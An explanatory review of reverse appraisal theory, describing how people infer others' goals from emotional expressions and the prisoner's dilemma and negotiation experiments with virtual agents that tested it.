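# Reverse appraisal: Jonathan Gratch and Celso de Melo on inferring goals from emotional expressions

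## How people might infer goals from emotional expressions

Reverse appraisal is a theory in social psychology about how people work out what someone else wants. According to the theory, when you see another person react emotionally to an event, you reason back from the reaction to how that person judged the event, and from the judgement to their goals and intentions. Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch, Peter Carnevale and Stephen Read developed the theory at the University of Southern California. Their main statement of it is a 2014 paper, *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, in which people played a simple game against virtual agents, computer-animated characters whose moves and facial expressions the experimenters controlled.

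The theory is about what you can learn from another person's emotional expression, such as a smile, when your own result depends partly on what that person does next. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2010), in *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making*, point out that people in this position usually don't know what matters to the other person or how much that person stands to gain or lose. The other person may also have good reason to hide this. An emotional reaction is one of the few clues available.

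### Appraisal and its reversal

Reverse appraisal builds on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion arises when a person judges an event against their own goals. This judgement is called an appraisal. The same event can therefore cause different emotions in different people. If two friends apply for the same job and one gets it, they feel differently about the news because they wanted different outcomes. Appraisal can be instant and unconscious, or it can involve deliberate thought.

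Theorists differ on the details, but *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) finds broad agreement on the dimensions that people judge. These include how new the event is, whether it bears on one's goals, how certain it is, who is responsible for it, whether one can cope with it and whether it breaks a social norm. The 2014 experiments use only two dimensions, goal conduciveness (how far an event helps or hinders one's goals) and blameworthiness (who is responsible for it). People feel joy when an event helps their goals, and sadness, anger or regret when it hinders them. Anger also involves blaming someone else and regret involves blaming oneself, while sadness requires no blame.

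This is a simplification, as the researchers recognize. Gratch and de Melo say that anger also involves the power to do something about the obstacle. Van Kleef and colleagues link sadness to irrevocable loss and a low ability to cope. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals they left out may account for some of what people learn from a face.

De Melo and colleagues describe appraisal as a function that takes an event and a mental state and returns an emotion. In reverse appraisal, an observer uses the event and the emotion to infer the mental state. The observer first infers the appraisal from the event and the expression ("she likes this result", or "he doesn't like it and blames himself"). The observer then infers goals and likely behaviour from the appraisal ("so she wanted us both to cooperate, and will probably do it again").

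To infer someone's goals from an emotional expression, an observer needs to know what event the person is reacting to. A smile alone shows that something suits the person smiling, but not what. Gratch and de Melo compare appraisal theory to an equation that relates events, mental states, emotions and tendencies to act, so someone who can observe some of these can infer the rest. People can also infer the event if they know the goals. Hess (2025), in *Emotional Behavior*, describes an experiment in which participants worked out the rules of an invented ball game from spectators' faces. They knew which player each fan supported, so a happy fan meant that the fan's player had done well. This is the opposite of reverse appraisal, in which the observer uses a known event to infer goals.

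### The same smile in the prisoner's dilemma

De Melo and colleagues tested the theory with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. The two players choose at the same moment, without talking to each other, and then see what each has earned. These are the points in the 2014 paper:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
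|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 5, counterpart 5 | You 2, counterpart 7 |
| **You defect** | You 7, counterpart 2 | You 4, counterpart 4 |

Whatever the counterpart does, you earn more by defecting: 7 points instead of 5 if it cooperates, or 4 instead of 2 if it defects. The counterpart has the same incentive, but if you both defect, you get 4 points each instead of the 5 you would each get by cooperating. When the game runs over many rounds, you most need to know what the counterpart will do next, and its last move is weak evidence of that. A player who has just cooperated may plan to continue, or may be waiting for a good moment to defect.

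When both players cooperate, they score 5 points each. This is the largest joint total in the table (10 points, against 9 when one player defects alone and 8 when both defect), so a counterpart who wants both players to do well has reason to smile. A counterpart who cares only about its own score has reason for regret, because it would have scored 7 by defecting. Joy therefore suggests cooperative aims, and regret suggests that the counterpart wishes it had defected.

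When one player exploits the other by defecting while the other cooperates, the inference reverses, and the same smile points to the opposite goal. Suppose you have 2 points and the counterpart has 7. Joy now fits a player who wanted the extra points and doesn't mind that you got fewer. Regret fits a player who would rather have cooperated and may do so in the next round.

These inferences are uncertain. A selfish player might well smile at five points, since five is still better than four or two. An observer can only judge which goals an expression makes more likely, so it helps to write the inference in terms of probability.

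Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, do so with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(b,d | e,o) ∝ P(e | b,d,o) P(b,d)

Here b stands for the other person's beliefs, d for their desires, e for their emotion and o for the outcome of the event. P(b,d) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought those beliefs and desires were before seeing any emotion. P(e | b,d,o) is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel that emotion after that outcome, which is appraisal in its forward direction. P(b,d | e,o) is how likely the observer thinks those beliefs and desires are, given the emotion and the outcome. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate mental state, then scales the results to add up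 to 1. The formula includes beliefs because some emotions depend on them. Ong and colleagues give the example of someone who receives a gift and looks both surprised and happy. An observer can conclude that the person wanted the gift and didn't expect it.

An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose your counterpart is equally likely to be a cooperator or a competitor, and that after mutual cooperation a cooperator smiles with probability 0.8 and a competitor with probability 0.2. The probability of facing a cooperator who smiles is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of facing a competitor who smiles is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If you see a smile, the probability that you are facing a cooperator is therefore 0.40/0.50, or 80%. Now suppose the counterpart smiles after exploiting you, which a cooperator would do with probability 0.1 and a competitor with probability 0.8. The same calculation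 gives 0.05 and 0.40, so the probability of a cooperator is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%.

The inference depends on the ratio between the two figures. If cooperators and competitors smiled equally often after some outcome, you could infer nothing from a smile. A straight face is also evidence. On the same invented numbers, there is about an 82% probability that a counterpart who exploits you and does not smile is a cooperator.

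The 11% estimate looks too high because it starts from even odds, ignoring the fact that the counterpart has just defected. Ong and colleagues left the agent's own actions out of their formula for simplicity, but in this game the outcome depends on both players' actions. If the defection has already lowered your estimate to 20%, the smile lowers it to about 3%, a much smaller drop in absolute terms than from 50% to 11%. People may infer even less than that from the smile. In one of the 2014 experiments, participants in the exploited position expected about as little cooperation from a smiling counterpart as from one that showed no emotion.

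There is another gap between the formula and real life, which is that observers see faces and have to guess at emotions. Ong and colleagues therefore give a longer version in which x is the visible expression:

P(b,d | x,o) ∝ P(b,d) Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b,d,o)

The sum covers every emotion the person might be feeling, with each weighted by how likely it is to produce that expression. (The smiling probabilities in the example above already combine the two steps.) The extra step adds little error with the exaggerated, posed faces common in emotion research, since people name the emotion correctly more than 80% of the time. Spontaneous faces are much harder to read. In a study Hess reports that used still pictures of them, accuracy ranged from 32% for sadness to 73% for happiness.

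### Sources and rivals

The idea that people reason back from emotions is older than the 2014 paper. Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, trace it to attribution theory, the study of how ordinary people explain events. In a 1982 experiment by Bernard Weiner and colleagues, observers learned how a teacher had reacted to a student's failure. They concluded that an angry teacher thought the student hadn't tried, and that a teacher who felt pity thought the student lacked ability. But attribution theorists had school achievement in mind and generally assumed explicit reasoning. Appraisal theory better fits the way people form impressions from faces, which is quick and largely automatic.

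The key evidence for faces comes from *Facial expressions allow inference of both emotions and their components* (Scherer and Grandjean, 2008). Participants saw photos of seven emotional expressions and judged each in terms of emotion categories, appraisals, social messages or action tendencies. They judged emotions and appraisals more accurately, and with more confidence, than messages or action tendencies. This supports the first step of reverse appraisal, from the face to the appraisal. The lower accuracy for action tendencies also fits the idea that people infer intentions indirectly. But as de Melo and colleagues note, Scherer and Grandjean did not test whether people go on to infer intentions, so the study is not evidence for the second step.

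Shlomo Hareli and Ursula Hess studied how observers use a person's emotion to infer how the person appraised an event, and use that appraisal to infer the person's character. In a 2010 study, they asked participants to imagine interviewing a job candidate who described a failure in a previous job and said they had reacted with anger, with sadness or neutrally. Participants rated the candidate's personality and how the candidate had appraised the failure. They rated the angry candidate as more aggressive and self-confident than the sad one. Hareli and Hess then used mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect runs through a measured intermediate variable. The emotion's effect on perceived aggressiveness ran through the appraisal that the matter was urgent, and its effect on perceived self-confidence ran through the appraisal that it was unpleasant. Hareli and Hess call this process reverse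 engineering. It is very close to reverse appraisal, but their observer infers a lasting trait, while the observer in the work of de Melo and colleagues infers a goal and the next move.

Hareli and Hess also acknowledge that people can use shortcuts. Someone who sees a stranger in a rage may conclude, without reconstructing any appraisal, that the stranger is violent, because they have often seen rage and violence together in life and on screen. Stereotypes can also override the inference. In a study they cite by Brescoll and Uhlmann, observers saw men who got angry about a failure at work as higher in status than men who were sad, but women gained no status from anger because observers attributed it to their personality.

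Van Kleef and colleagues offer a wider framework, the emotions as social information (EASI) model, in which expressions affect observers by two routes. On the inferential path, observers draw conclusions from an expression. On the affective path, the expression makes them feel something, often by contagion, and the feeling shapes what they do. The two paths can lead to opposite responses. If your opponent in a negotiation is angry, you may get angry yourself and want to retaliate, or you may infer that they have reached their limit and decide to concede. Van Kleef and colleagues expect inference to have more influence when the situation is competitive and when the observer is motivated to think about what the expression means. There is little dispute that both routes exist. *The Social Effects of Emotions* (2022), a review of the field, reports that expressions affect behaviour through both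 inferences and affective reactions.

De Melo and colleagues present reverse appraisal as the mechanism of the inferential path in the EASI model. The model already included the claim that an emotion reveals how a person regards the situation, and they add an account of how an observer infers the person's intentions from this. They also use context in more detail than Van Kleef and colleagues, who classify the whole setting as cooperative or competitive and predict that a partner's happiness invites cooperation in the first and exploitation in the second. In reverse appraisal, the meaning of a smile can change between rounds of the same game, depending on what has just happened.

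People's feelings about an expression also depend on context, so this sensitivity to context doesn't prove that they are inferring goals rather than just catching feelings. Van Kleef and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanzetta and Englis in which people who expected to cooperate with someone showed matching reactions to that person's pleasure or distress, in their facial muscles and level of arousal, while people who expected to compete showed the opposite reactions. Someone who sees a rival smile might defect out of irritation, without thinking about the rival's goals.

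The remaining alternative explanation is social appraisal, in which another person's emotion changes your own appraisal of a situation, and so your own emotion. Gratch and de Melo illustrate it with a study of students who received a poor grade. The students reacted more angrily when other students were angry about it, and more sadly when the others were sad. Despite the similar name, reverse appraisal is a way of learning about the person who shows the emotion, and the observer may feel nothing in particular.

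### Two limits of the claim

Reverse appraisal is a claim about observers, so it doesn't require the person or character who smiles to feel anything. This is why de Melo and colleagues could test it with animated faces. Psychologists disagree about how closely expressions follow inner states, but Hess considers it largely undisputed that observers take expressions as signs of inner states and act accordingly. This also leaves observers open to manipulation by anyone who can convincingly fake an expression such as regret.

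Reverse appraisal could be true even if appraisal theory is false, as Gratch and de Melo say themselves. Appraisal theory is about how emotions arise, while reverse appraisal is about what people conclude from them, and those conclusions may rest only on a folk theory of how emotions work. Appraisal theory has serious competitors. Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell, for instance, hold that people basically feel good or bad and more or less aroused, and sort these feelings into anger or sadness using concepts learned from their culture. If they are right, anger may have no fixed pattern of appraisals behind it, but an observer could still infer from an angry face that the person blames someone.

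This independence protects the theory, but it also means that evidence for reverse appraisal doesn't show that observers' inferences are correct. Ong and colleagues note that an observer's folk theory depends on personal history and culture, and that someone judging a person from another culture may interpret the event using the wrong norms.

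## Experiments in the prisoner's dilemma and the 2014 paper

The 2014 paper built on several earlier experiments with virtual agents. In *Reverse Appraisal*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) had people play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of two virtual agents. Every agent began with the same fixed sequence of five moves, four of them cooperative, and then played tit-for-tat, repeating the participant's previous move. The agents differed only in their facial expressions. A cooperative agent smiled after mutual cooperation, a competitive agent smiled after exploiting the participant, and both looked angry when the participant exploited them. A control agent showed no emotion.

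In the first experiment, people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the cooperative agent and 24.3% with the control agent, so the cooperative agent's facial expressions seemed to increase cooperation. In the second, the competitive agent's expressions did not reduce it, as people cooperated in 23.2% of rounds with both that agent and the control agent.

The cooperative agent's advantage depended on the order of play, and came almost entirely from people who had met the control agent first. In the third experiment, which set the cooperative agent against the competitive one, people who met the competitive agent first cooperated more with the cooperative agent (44.0% against 32.2%). People who met the cooperative agent first cooperated less with it (37.4% against 49.4%), though this difference was not statistically significant. De Melo and colleagues compare the first result to the good-cop/bad-cop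 routine, in which people respond better to a friendly opponent after a tough one. That explanation may be right, but reverse appraisal alone doesn't predict such an effect.

The 2011 analyses also excluded anyone who never saw an agent smile, 10 of the 48 people in the first experiment. The cooperative agent smiled only if the participant cooperated, so this removed some of the least cooperative players. The researchers report that including these people gives the same pattern in the first two experiments. In the third, they excluded 13 of 51 people, which should leave 38, but their results cover only 34.

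### Joy and regret in real play

Each participant in the 2014 paper met only one counterpart, which avoids order effects. In Experiment 1, 40 people played 25 rounds against an agent called Ethan, who opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat. For half of them, Ethan showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. For the other half, de Melo and colleagues swapped the two expressions. Ethan's face stayed neutral after the other outcomes. People cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second.

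This is good evidence that context matters, since both versions used the same two expressions. But the sample is small, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 40 percentage points. Tit-for-tat can also magnify a small difference, because a participant who cooperates gets cooperation back in the next round. The two versions of Ethan may therefore have made different moves even though they followed the same rule.

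Experiment 1 had no counterpart with a blank face, so it can't show whether the cooperative expressions attracted people or the competitive ones put them off. The 2011 results suggest that the cooperative expressions attracted people. However, the next experiment suggests that people take regret after mutual cooperation as a bad sign, and the competitive agent of 2011 never showed it.

### Faces and sentences

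Experiment 2 tested whether a face has the same effect as a plain statement of the appraisal behind it. De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people online to imagine the first round of a game with Ethan, told them the outcome and showed them a video of his reaction. Ethan expressed himself with his face, with a typed sentence, with both or with neither. For joy the sentence was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". Participants then rated how likely Ethan was to cooperate in the next round, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). These are the average ratings:

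| Emotion and outcome | Neither | Face | Sentence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Joy after Ethan exploits you | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Regret after Ethan exploits you | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

In three of the four cases, the face and the sentence moved expectations in the same direction and by similar amounts. After mutual cooperation, the smile alone added 1.23 points and the sentence alone added 0.98. If they had carried separate information, the two together should have added about 2.2 points, but they added only 0.80. People who had one seem to have learned little more from the other.

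Still, two messages can have the same effect for different reasons. The study did not test a sentence that named the emotion, such as "I am happy", which might have worked just as well without mentioning an appraisal. The regret sentence is also close to an apology, which people might trust simply because it is an apology.

Joy after exploitation made no difference in either form. De Melo and colleagues suggest that expectations were already nearly as low as they could go, that the defection drew all the attention, or that people assumed Ethan was pleased without needing to see it. In an earlier version of the study, however, *Reverse appraisal* (2012), de Melo, Gratch and colleagues found that a smile after exploitation lowered expectations from 3.11 to 2.37. Each participant in that version saw several expressions after the same outcome, which makes small differences easier to detect. The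 effect may therefore exist but be too weak to detect with the 2014 design.

### What mediation analysis adds

Experiments 1 and 2 show that expressions matter, but not that people work out the other player's appraisals along the way. Experiment 3 measured this middle step. In it, 145 students actually played 15 rounds against one of four versions of Ethan. Each version showed one emotion (joy or regret) after one outcome (mutual cooperation or exploiting the participant). After seeing Ethan's reaction and before choosing their next move, participants answered six questions about how he saw the result. Four were about goal conduciveness, including how pleasant the situation was for him. The other two were about how much he blamed himself and how much he blamed the participant.

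De Melo and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each expression's effect ran through these ratings, the intermediate variables. Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, describe this indirect effect as the product of two numbers: how much the expression changes the intermediate variable, and how much the outcome changes with the intermediate variable when the expression stays the same. For example, if a smile raised the goal-conduciveness rating by 2 points, and each extra point was associated with a 0.1 increase in the measure of cooperation among people who saw the same face, the indirect effect would be 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

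These are the actual estimates for joy after mutual cooperation:

| Route from Ethan's smile to the next decision | Indirect effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conduciveness | .256 | .142 to .394 |
| Self-blame | .025 | −.016 to .151 |
| Participant-blame | −.041 | −.178 to .016 |
| All three together | .240 | .124 to .381 |

The intervals come from repeating the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data. Apart from the interval for the total, only the one for goal conduciveness excludes zero. So the smile went with more cooperation to the extent that people thought Ethan liked the result, and perhaps because they thought so. Regret after mutual cooperation also affected cooperation through goal conduciveness, but in the opposite direction (−.458). Regret after exploitation affected it through self-blame (.170), as the theory predicts for someone who wishes he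 had not defected. Joy after exploitation again had no detectable effect.

The weakness of this method is the second number. De Melo and colleagues assigned the faces at random, but could not assign what people thought about them. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, point out that this part of the evidence is essentially correlational, so a third variable may explain it. For example, a trusting person might be quicker to assume that Ethan enjoyed cooperating and more willing to cooperate.

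Spencer and colleagues add that measuring a mental process can trigger it. The appraisal questions came before the decision in Experiment 3 and before the question about expectations in Experiments 4 and 5. Someone who has just been asked whether Ethan blames himself may draw a conclusion they would not otherwise have drawn. Experiments 1 and 2 included no such questions, so prompting can't explain their results, but they did not measure the middle step.

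### Every outcome and five expressions

In real play, participants partly determine which outcomes they see, so for Experiment 4 the researchers went back to imagined games, in which they could choose the outcome. They recruited 1,256 people online and divided them among 20 conditions, which paired each of the four possible outcomes with each of five expressions: neutral, joy, sadness, anger and regret.

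Averaged over the four outcomes, no expression made Ethan seem reliably more or less likely to cooperate. The effect of an expression depended on the outcome. A smile raised expectations of cooperation after mutual cooperation, lowered them after mutual defection and made no significant difference after Ethan exploited the participant. Reverse appraisal predicts this pattern, which counts against the view that a genuine smile always signals a cooperator.

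The effect on expectations was small, however. Setting aside the other factors in the design, the combination of expression and outcome accounted for about 5% of the variation in expectations, while the expression accounted for about 38% of the variation in perceived goal conduciveness. People had a much clearer idea of whether Ethan liked the result than of what he would do next.

The mediation results mostly fit the theory. When participants had exploited Ethan, his anger lowered their expectations mainly because they thought he blamed them (−.564). When Ethan had exploited participants, his regret raised their expectations mainly because they thought he blamed himself (.683).

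The result for joy after exploitation is more puzzling. The smile did not significantly change expectations overall, but it had a large negative indirect effect through goal conduciveness (−.991). Rucker and colleagues explain that an indirect effect can be hidden by an opposite effect through something the researchers didn't measure. Perhaps people concluded that Ethan liked exploiting them, but also found a smiling face friendlier than a blank one. If so, they inferred something from the smile besides appraisals.

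The faces were another source of uncertainty. In a separate check, 29 people rated the regret face almost as high for sadness (3.59 out of 7) as for regret (3.97). The sad face was clearer, at 5.10 for sadness and 3.28 for regret. In Experiment 4, sadness after exploitation also raised expectations partly through self-blame, even though sadness requires no blame in the version of appraisal theory the researchers used. Participants may have confused the two expressions. They may also have reasonably inferred self-blame from the context, since a player who has just defected and looks unhappy about the result is mostly responsible for it.

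### The causal chain

Spencer and colleagues recommend a different way to test a middle step when researchers can both measure and manipulate it. Researchers show in one experiment that the cause changes the middle step, and in another that changing the middle step changes the result. In an example they give from 1974, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants and behaved more distantly towards the Black ones. In a second experiment, interviewers treated some white applicants in the same distant way, and those applicants performed worse. Together, the experiments suggest how an interviewer's prejudice can produce the poor performance the interviewer expects, without statistical analysis of mediation.

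In reverse appraisal, people infer someone's appraisal from their expression, then use it to judge how likely that person is to cooperate. Experiment 4 had already established the first step by showing that randomly assigned faces changed people's ratings of Ethan's appraisals. Experiment 5 tested the second. De Melo and colleagues gave 426 people online the same imagined games, but showed them a still picture of Ethan's neutral face with a typed sentence stating his appraisal. The sentences for joy and regret came from Experiment 2. For sadness Ethan wrote "I do not like this outcome", and for anger he added "and I blame you for it".

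The sentences changed perceived appraisals as intended. For instance, participants rated Ethan's self-blame at 6.38 after the regret sentence and 3.01 after a neutral one. As with the faces, the sentences had no main effect on expectations, but their effect varied with the outcome. The researchers pooled the data from Experiments 4 and 5 and found no statistically significant difference between the patterns for faces and for sentences.

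This is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis because each participant read a randomly assigned appraisal, but it is not conclusive. The most relevant comparison tested whether faces and sentences combined differently with the outcomes, and it came fairly close to significance (p = .093). Experiment 5 had only about 20 people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference. De Melo and colleagues think there may be subtle differences when the participant exploited Ethan.

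Spencer and colleagues also require researchers to measure the same process in one experiment that they manipulate in the other. A sentence that states an appraisal may not create the same belief as a face that only hints at it. In the 2012 study, a guilty face after exploitation received a self-blame rating of 4.39, compared with 6.38 for the regret sentence, although the two studies are not exactly comparable. A sentence also shows that Ethan is willing to explain himself, which a face does not.

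### The participants' own feelings

None of the five experiments measured how participants felt, so the affective path remains a possible explanation. Ethan's smile might put you in a good mood, which could lead you to rate him as pleased and also to cooperate.

De Melo and colleagues nevertheless write that "we can exclude alternative explanations such as affective processes". Their reason is that in many cases appraisals "fully mediated" the effect, meaning that the expression had no significant remaining effect once the analysis accounted for appraisals. Rucker and colleagues had already shown why this doesn't follow. In one experiment they describe, people who had to list ten favourable thoughts about an issue ended up liking it less than people who had to list two. Their lower confidence in those thoughts seemed to explain the whole effect. But when the researchers also counted the unfavourable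 thoughts that had come to mind, these explained part of it too. Small samples make the problem worse, because a remaining effect is more likely to fall short of significance.

Later in the same paper, de Melo and colleagues take a more cautious position, the one their evidence supports. They accept that affective processes and social appraisal (in which another person's emotion changes your own appraisal) may operate alongside reverse appraisal, and they recommend that future studies measure participants' own emotions and appraisals.

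The causal-chain design is their best answer to the objection. Participants in Experiment 5 saw no emotional expression they could mimic, so simple contagion from Ethan's face can't explain the results. But reading "I blame you for it" could still make someone angry or guilty, and that feeling could affect what they expect.

They also argue that the prisoner's dilemma particularly favours inference. Participants understood the game and wanted points for themselves, so Ethan's expression was mainly useful for predicting his next move. They also suggest that feelings might matter more with a teammate, and that social appraisal might matter more when two people face an ambiguous problem together. This makes reverse appraisal a more plausible explanation of these experiments, but also limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

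### Cooperation and rationality

De Melo and colleagues argue that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma need not be an error, even though it departs from the standard prediction of game theory. Researchers often treat this departure as a failure of either the people or the theory. The participants in the study saw evidence of the other player's intentions, compared it with that player's past behaviour and decided what to do. The traditional analysis assumes that the players can't communicate, but in newer models even costless signals can count as evidence.

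The argument works only for repeated games. In a single round, defection always earns more, whatever a smile reveals about the other player. Over many rounds, your move can affect what the other player does later. Against a tit-for-tat player who has just cooperated, constant defection earns 7 points once and then 4 a round, while constant cooperation earns 5 a round, which adds up to more if more than three rounds remain. The standard case for defecting in every round starts from the last one, where there are no later moves to influence, and works backwards. It requires each player to be sure that the other is selfish and will reason the same way, and a smile after mutual cooperation is a reason to doubt that.

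The 2012 paper acknowledges, though, that a selfish player may use evidence that someone will cooperate to exploit them. The evidence can also be unreliable. Both versions of Ethan played tit-for-tat in Experiment 1, so the differences in his expressions didn't reflect a difference in strategy. A participant who took the competitive expressions as a warning and kept defecting earned 4 points a round, even though Ethan would have returned cooperation.

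## Experiments in negotiation and with other kinds of opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know the payoffs and choose between two moves. In a negotiation, each side usually hides its limit, the worst deal it would accept. If people use reverse appraisal here too, you should be able to learn something about a buyer's limit from the buyer's reaction to your offer.

### Anger and happiness in a phone sale

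Most of this research uses one task. In the doctoral thesis *Emotion in social conflict*, van Kleef (2004) had 128 students in Amsterdam sell a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer over a computer. They negotiated the price, the warranty period and the length of the service contract. The best price earned the seller 400 points, the best warranty 120 and the best service contract 240, so a perfect deal was worth 760. Sellers didn't know how many points the buyer would get. The buyer was really a program, whose offers rose from 110 to 285 points for the seller over six rounds.

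After the first, third and fifth rounds, sellers saw a message about what the buyer planned to offer next. Some messages also expressed an emotion, such as "this offer makes me really angry" or "I am happy with this offer". Van Kleef told sellers that the buyer didn't know they could see these messages, so that the emotions would seem sincere rather than tactical. He mainly measured how many points sellers demanded in each round. By the sixth round, they had given up an average of 210 points to an angry buyer, 173 to one who showed no emotion and 122 to a happy one.

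Van Kleef had set out two competing predictions: sellers would either catch the buyer's anger and refuse to concede, or take it as a sign of the buyer's limit and concede. Sellers reported more anger after dealing with an angry buyer (3.16 on a five-point scale, against 2.48 after a neutral one), but they still conceded more. However, van Kleef asked about feelings after the bargaining, so sellers may have been angry because they had conceded so much. The 2014 experiments lack comparable evidence about participants' own feelings.

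In a second experiment, sellers also estimated the buyer's limits. The journal version, *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), attributes the effect of emotion to "tracking", in which negotiators use clues to work out the other side's limit and adjust their demands. Tracking is close to reverse appraisal but doesn't specify an appraisal between the emotion and the limit.

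De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, repeated the phone sale but told participants that the buyer was a computer agent. The agent expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in typed sentences or with an animated face. It reacted three seconds after the participant's offer, so that people would take the emotion as a response to the offer. They cite an experiment by Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) in which emotions had the usual effect only when they were about the offer, not the person. This fits reverse appraisal, in which what people infer from an emotion depends on the event that caused it.

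The main measure in the 2011 study was the demand difference, or how many points a negotiator gives up between the first offer and a later one. These are the averages in the two studies:

| Buyer | Angry | No emotion | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Kleef: supposed person, text | 210 | 173 | 122 |
| de Melo and colleagues: computer, text | 180 | 111 | 44 |
| de Melo and colleagues: computer, face | 128 | 91 | 55 |

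The order is the same in every row. In the 2011 study, people conceded significantly more to angry agents than to happy ones (151 points against 48, with text and faces combined), but neither amount differed significantly from the 100 points they conceded to neutral agents. The difference between text and faces was not significant either, though the groups were small. The happy face was also a weak signal, since people rated its happiness at only 2.85 out of 7, compared with 2.15 for the neutral face.

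Another problem is that de Melo and colleagues recruited 150 people but excluded from the analysis the 24 who reached a deal before the sixth round. Van Kleef had used the same rule and found that it did not change the pattern, but the 2011 paper reports no such check. Each group began with 24 to 27 people. After the exclusions, 16 remained in the group that saw a happy face and 24 in the group that read happy text. If the agent's expression affected who settled early, excluding those people could distort the comparison.

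The agent also showed the same emotion whatever the participant offered, so an angry agent would react angrily even to a generous offer. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with appraisal theory. The study shows that anger and happiness can matter even when people are told that the buyer is a computer, but it does not show that people infer appraisals from these emotions.

### Guilt and the designers' trade-off

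De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2012) measured appraisals in the next study, *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*. They asked 204 people online to imagine the same phone sale with an agent called David. Everyone imagined making the same opening offer, which would earn them 655 points, and then watched a video of David's reaction. Participants judged how he saw the offer, guessed his counteroffer and said what they would offer next. The table's second column shows how many points participants would give up, and the third shows how far below 655 they expected David's counteroffer to be.

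| David's face | Points given up | Expected gap to David's counteroffer | Would negotiate with him again (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 52 | 97 | 5.63 |
| Neutral | 97 | 161 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 77 | 188 | 4.66 |
| Anger | 138 | 249 | 4.32 |
| Guilt | 126 | 242 | 4.83 |

For points given up, only the difference between joy and anger was significant at the 5% level, though the difference between joy and guilt came close.

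The result for guilt seems to contradict van Kleef's earlier work, in which people conceded less to a guilty counterpart. De Melo and colleagues attribute the difference to what happened before the expression. Guilt usually suggests that someone regrets a wrong and wants to make up for it, so the other side can ask for more. But David had not yet done anything wrong. He was only reacting to the participant's first offer, and they suggest that people took his guilty face as a plea for help.

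People may also have seen little guilt in the guilty face. They rated it higher for sadness (4.53) than for guilt (3.78), and thought David blamed them (4.88) more than himself (3.30). The mediation analysis also supports this explanation. People who saw more guilt tended to think the offer suited David less, which went with larger concessions. But they also tended to see more self-blame, which went with smaller concessions, as van Kleef's findings would predict. The second effect was not quite significant (p = .098), and the two roughly cancelled out.

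Goal conduciveness was the main intermediate variable for all four emotions. This fits reverse appraisal, but it may show little beyond people's ability to distinguish good feelings from bad. They could concede less when David looked pleased and more when he looked displeased without considering blame. De Melo and colleagues recognize this but warn against concluding that nothing else matters, because blame mattered in their prisoner's dilemma experiments. The analysis is also weaker than the one in the 2014 paper's third experiment because it starts from the emotions people thought they saw rather than the randomly assigned faces, so both steps are correlational. Because the negotiation was imaginary, people may also have described how they think emotions work rather than what they would do.

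De Melo and colleagues caution designers of negotiating agents that looking angry may win an agent concessions but will make people less keen to deal with it again. They say a smiling agent attracts people but may get worse deals, at least in the short run. The ratings give more support to the claim that smiling attracts people than to the claim that anger puts them off. Willingness to negotiate again was highest for the smiling David, but the angry David's rating of 4.32 was above the middle of the scale and not significantly below the neutral David's 4.80.

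Some evidence suggests that the effect of anger can last. The 2011 paper describes a study by van Kleef and De Dreu in which people who had faced an angry negotiator kept conceding in a second negotiation, even though the negotiator no longer showed anger. But those participants had to return, while a customer can usually choose not to.

### When an expression adds no information

In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, Antos, De Melo and colleagues (2011) had 88 participants play 1,056 negotiations over how to divide twelve virtual coins. After every three negotiations, participants picked one of the three agents as a partner for a trust game, for a total of 352 games. They could hand over some of their winnings to the agent. The amount tripled, and the agent returned between a third and two thirds of it.

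People chose among three agents that followed the same bargaining strategy but differed in their expressions. When the agents selfishly kept all but one coin, people chose the one that always looked angry more often than the one that always smiled, by 25 percentage points. When the agents returned concessions in kind, people preferred the smiling one by the same margin. Both differences were significant, but those for two other strategies were not. Antos and colleagues conclude that people trust an agent more when its expressions match its behaviour, though expressions had no effect on how much people entrusted to the agent they chose.

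In the negotiations themselves, expressions made almost no difference. People conceded no more to angry agents than to smiling ones, and didn't walk away from them more often. But people kept negotiating with a selfish agent for about two more rounds if it smiled, perhaps because they still hoped for a deal.

Antos and colleagues suggest that the agents were too predictable for people to learn anything new from their expressions. If you already know what an agent will offer next, its anger doesn't help you. Even the agent that was supposed to react to offers was probably uninformative. It smiled at any first offer worth at least 1.5 of a possible 72 points, and although the threshold rose by 1.5 points a round, it would still have smiled at most offers.

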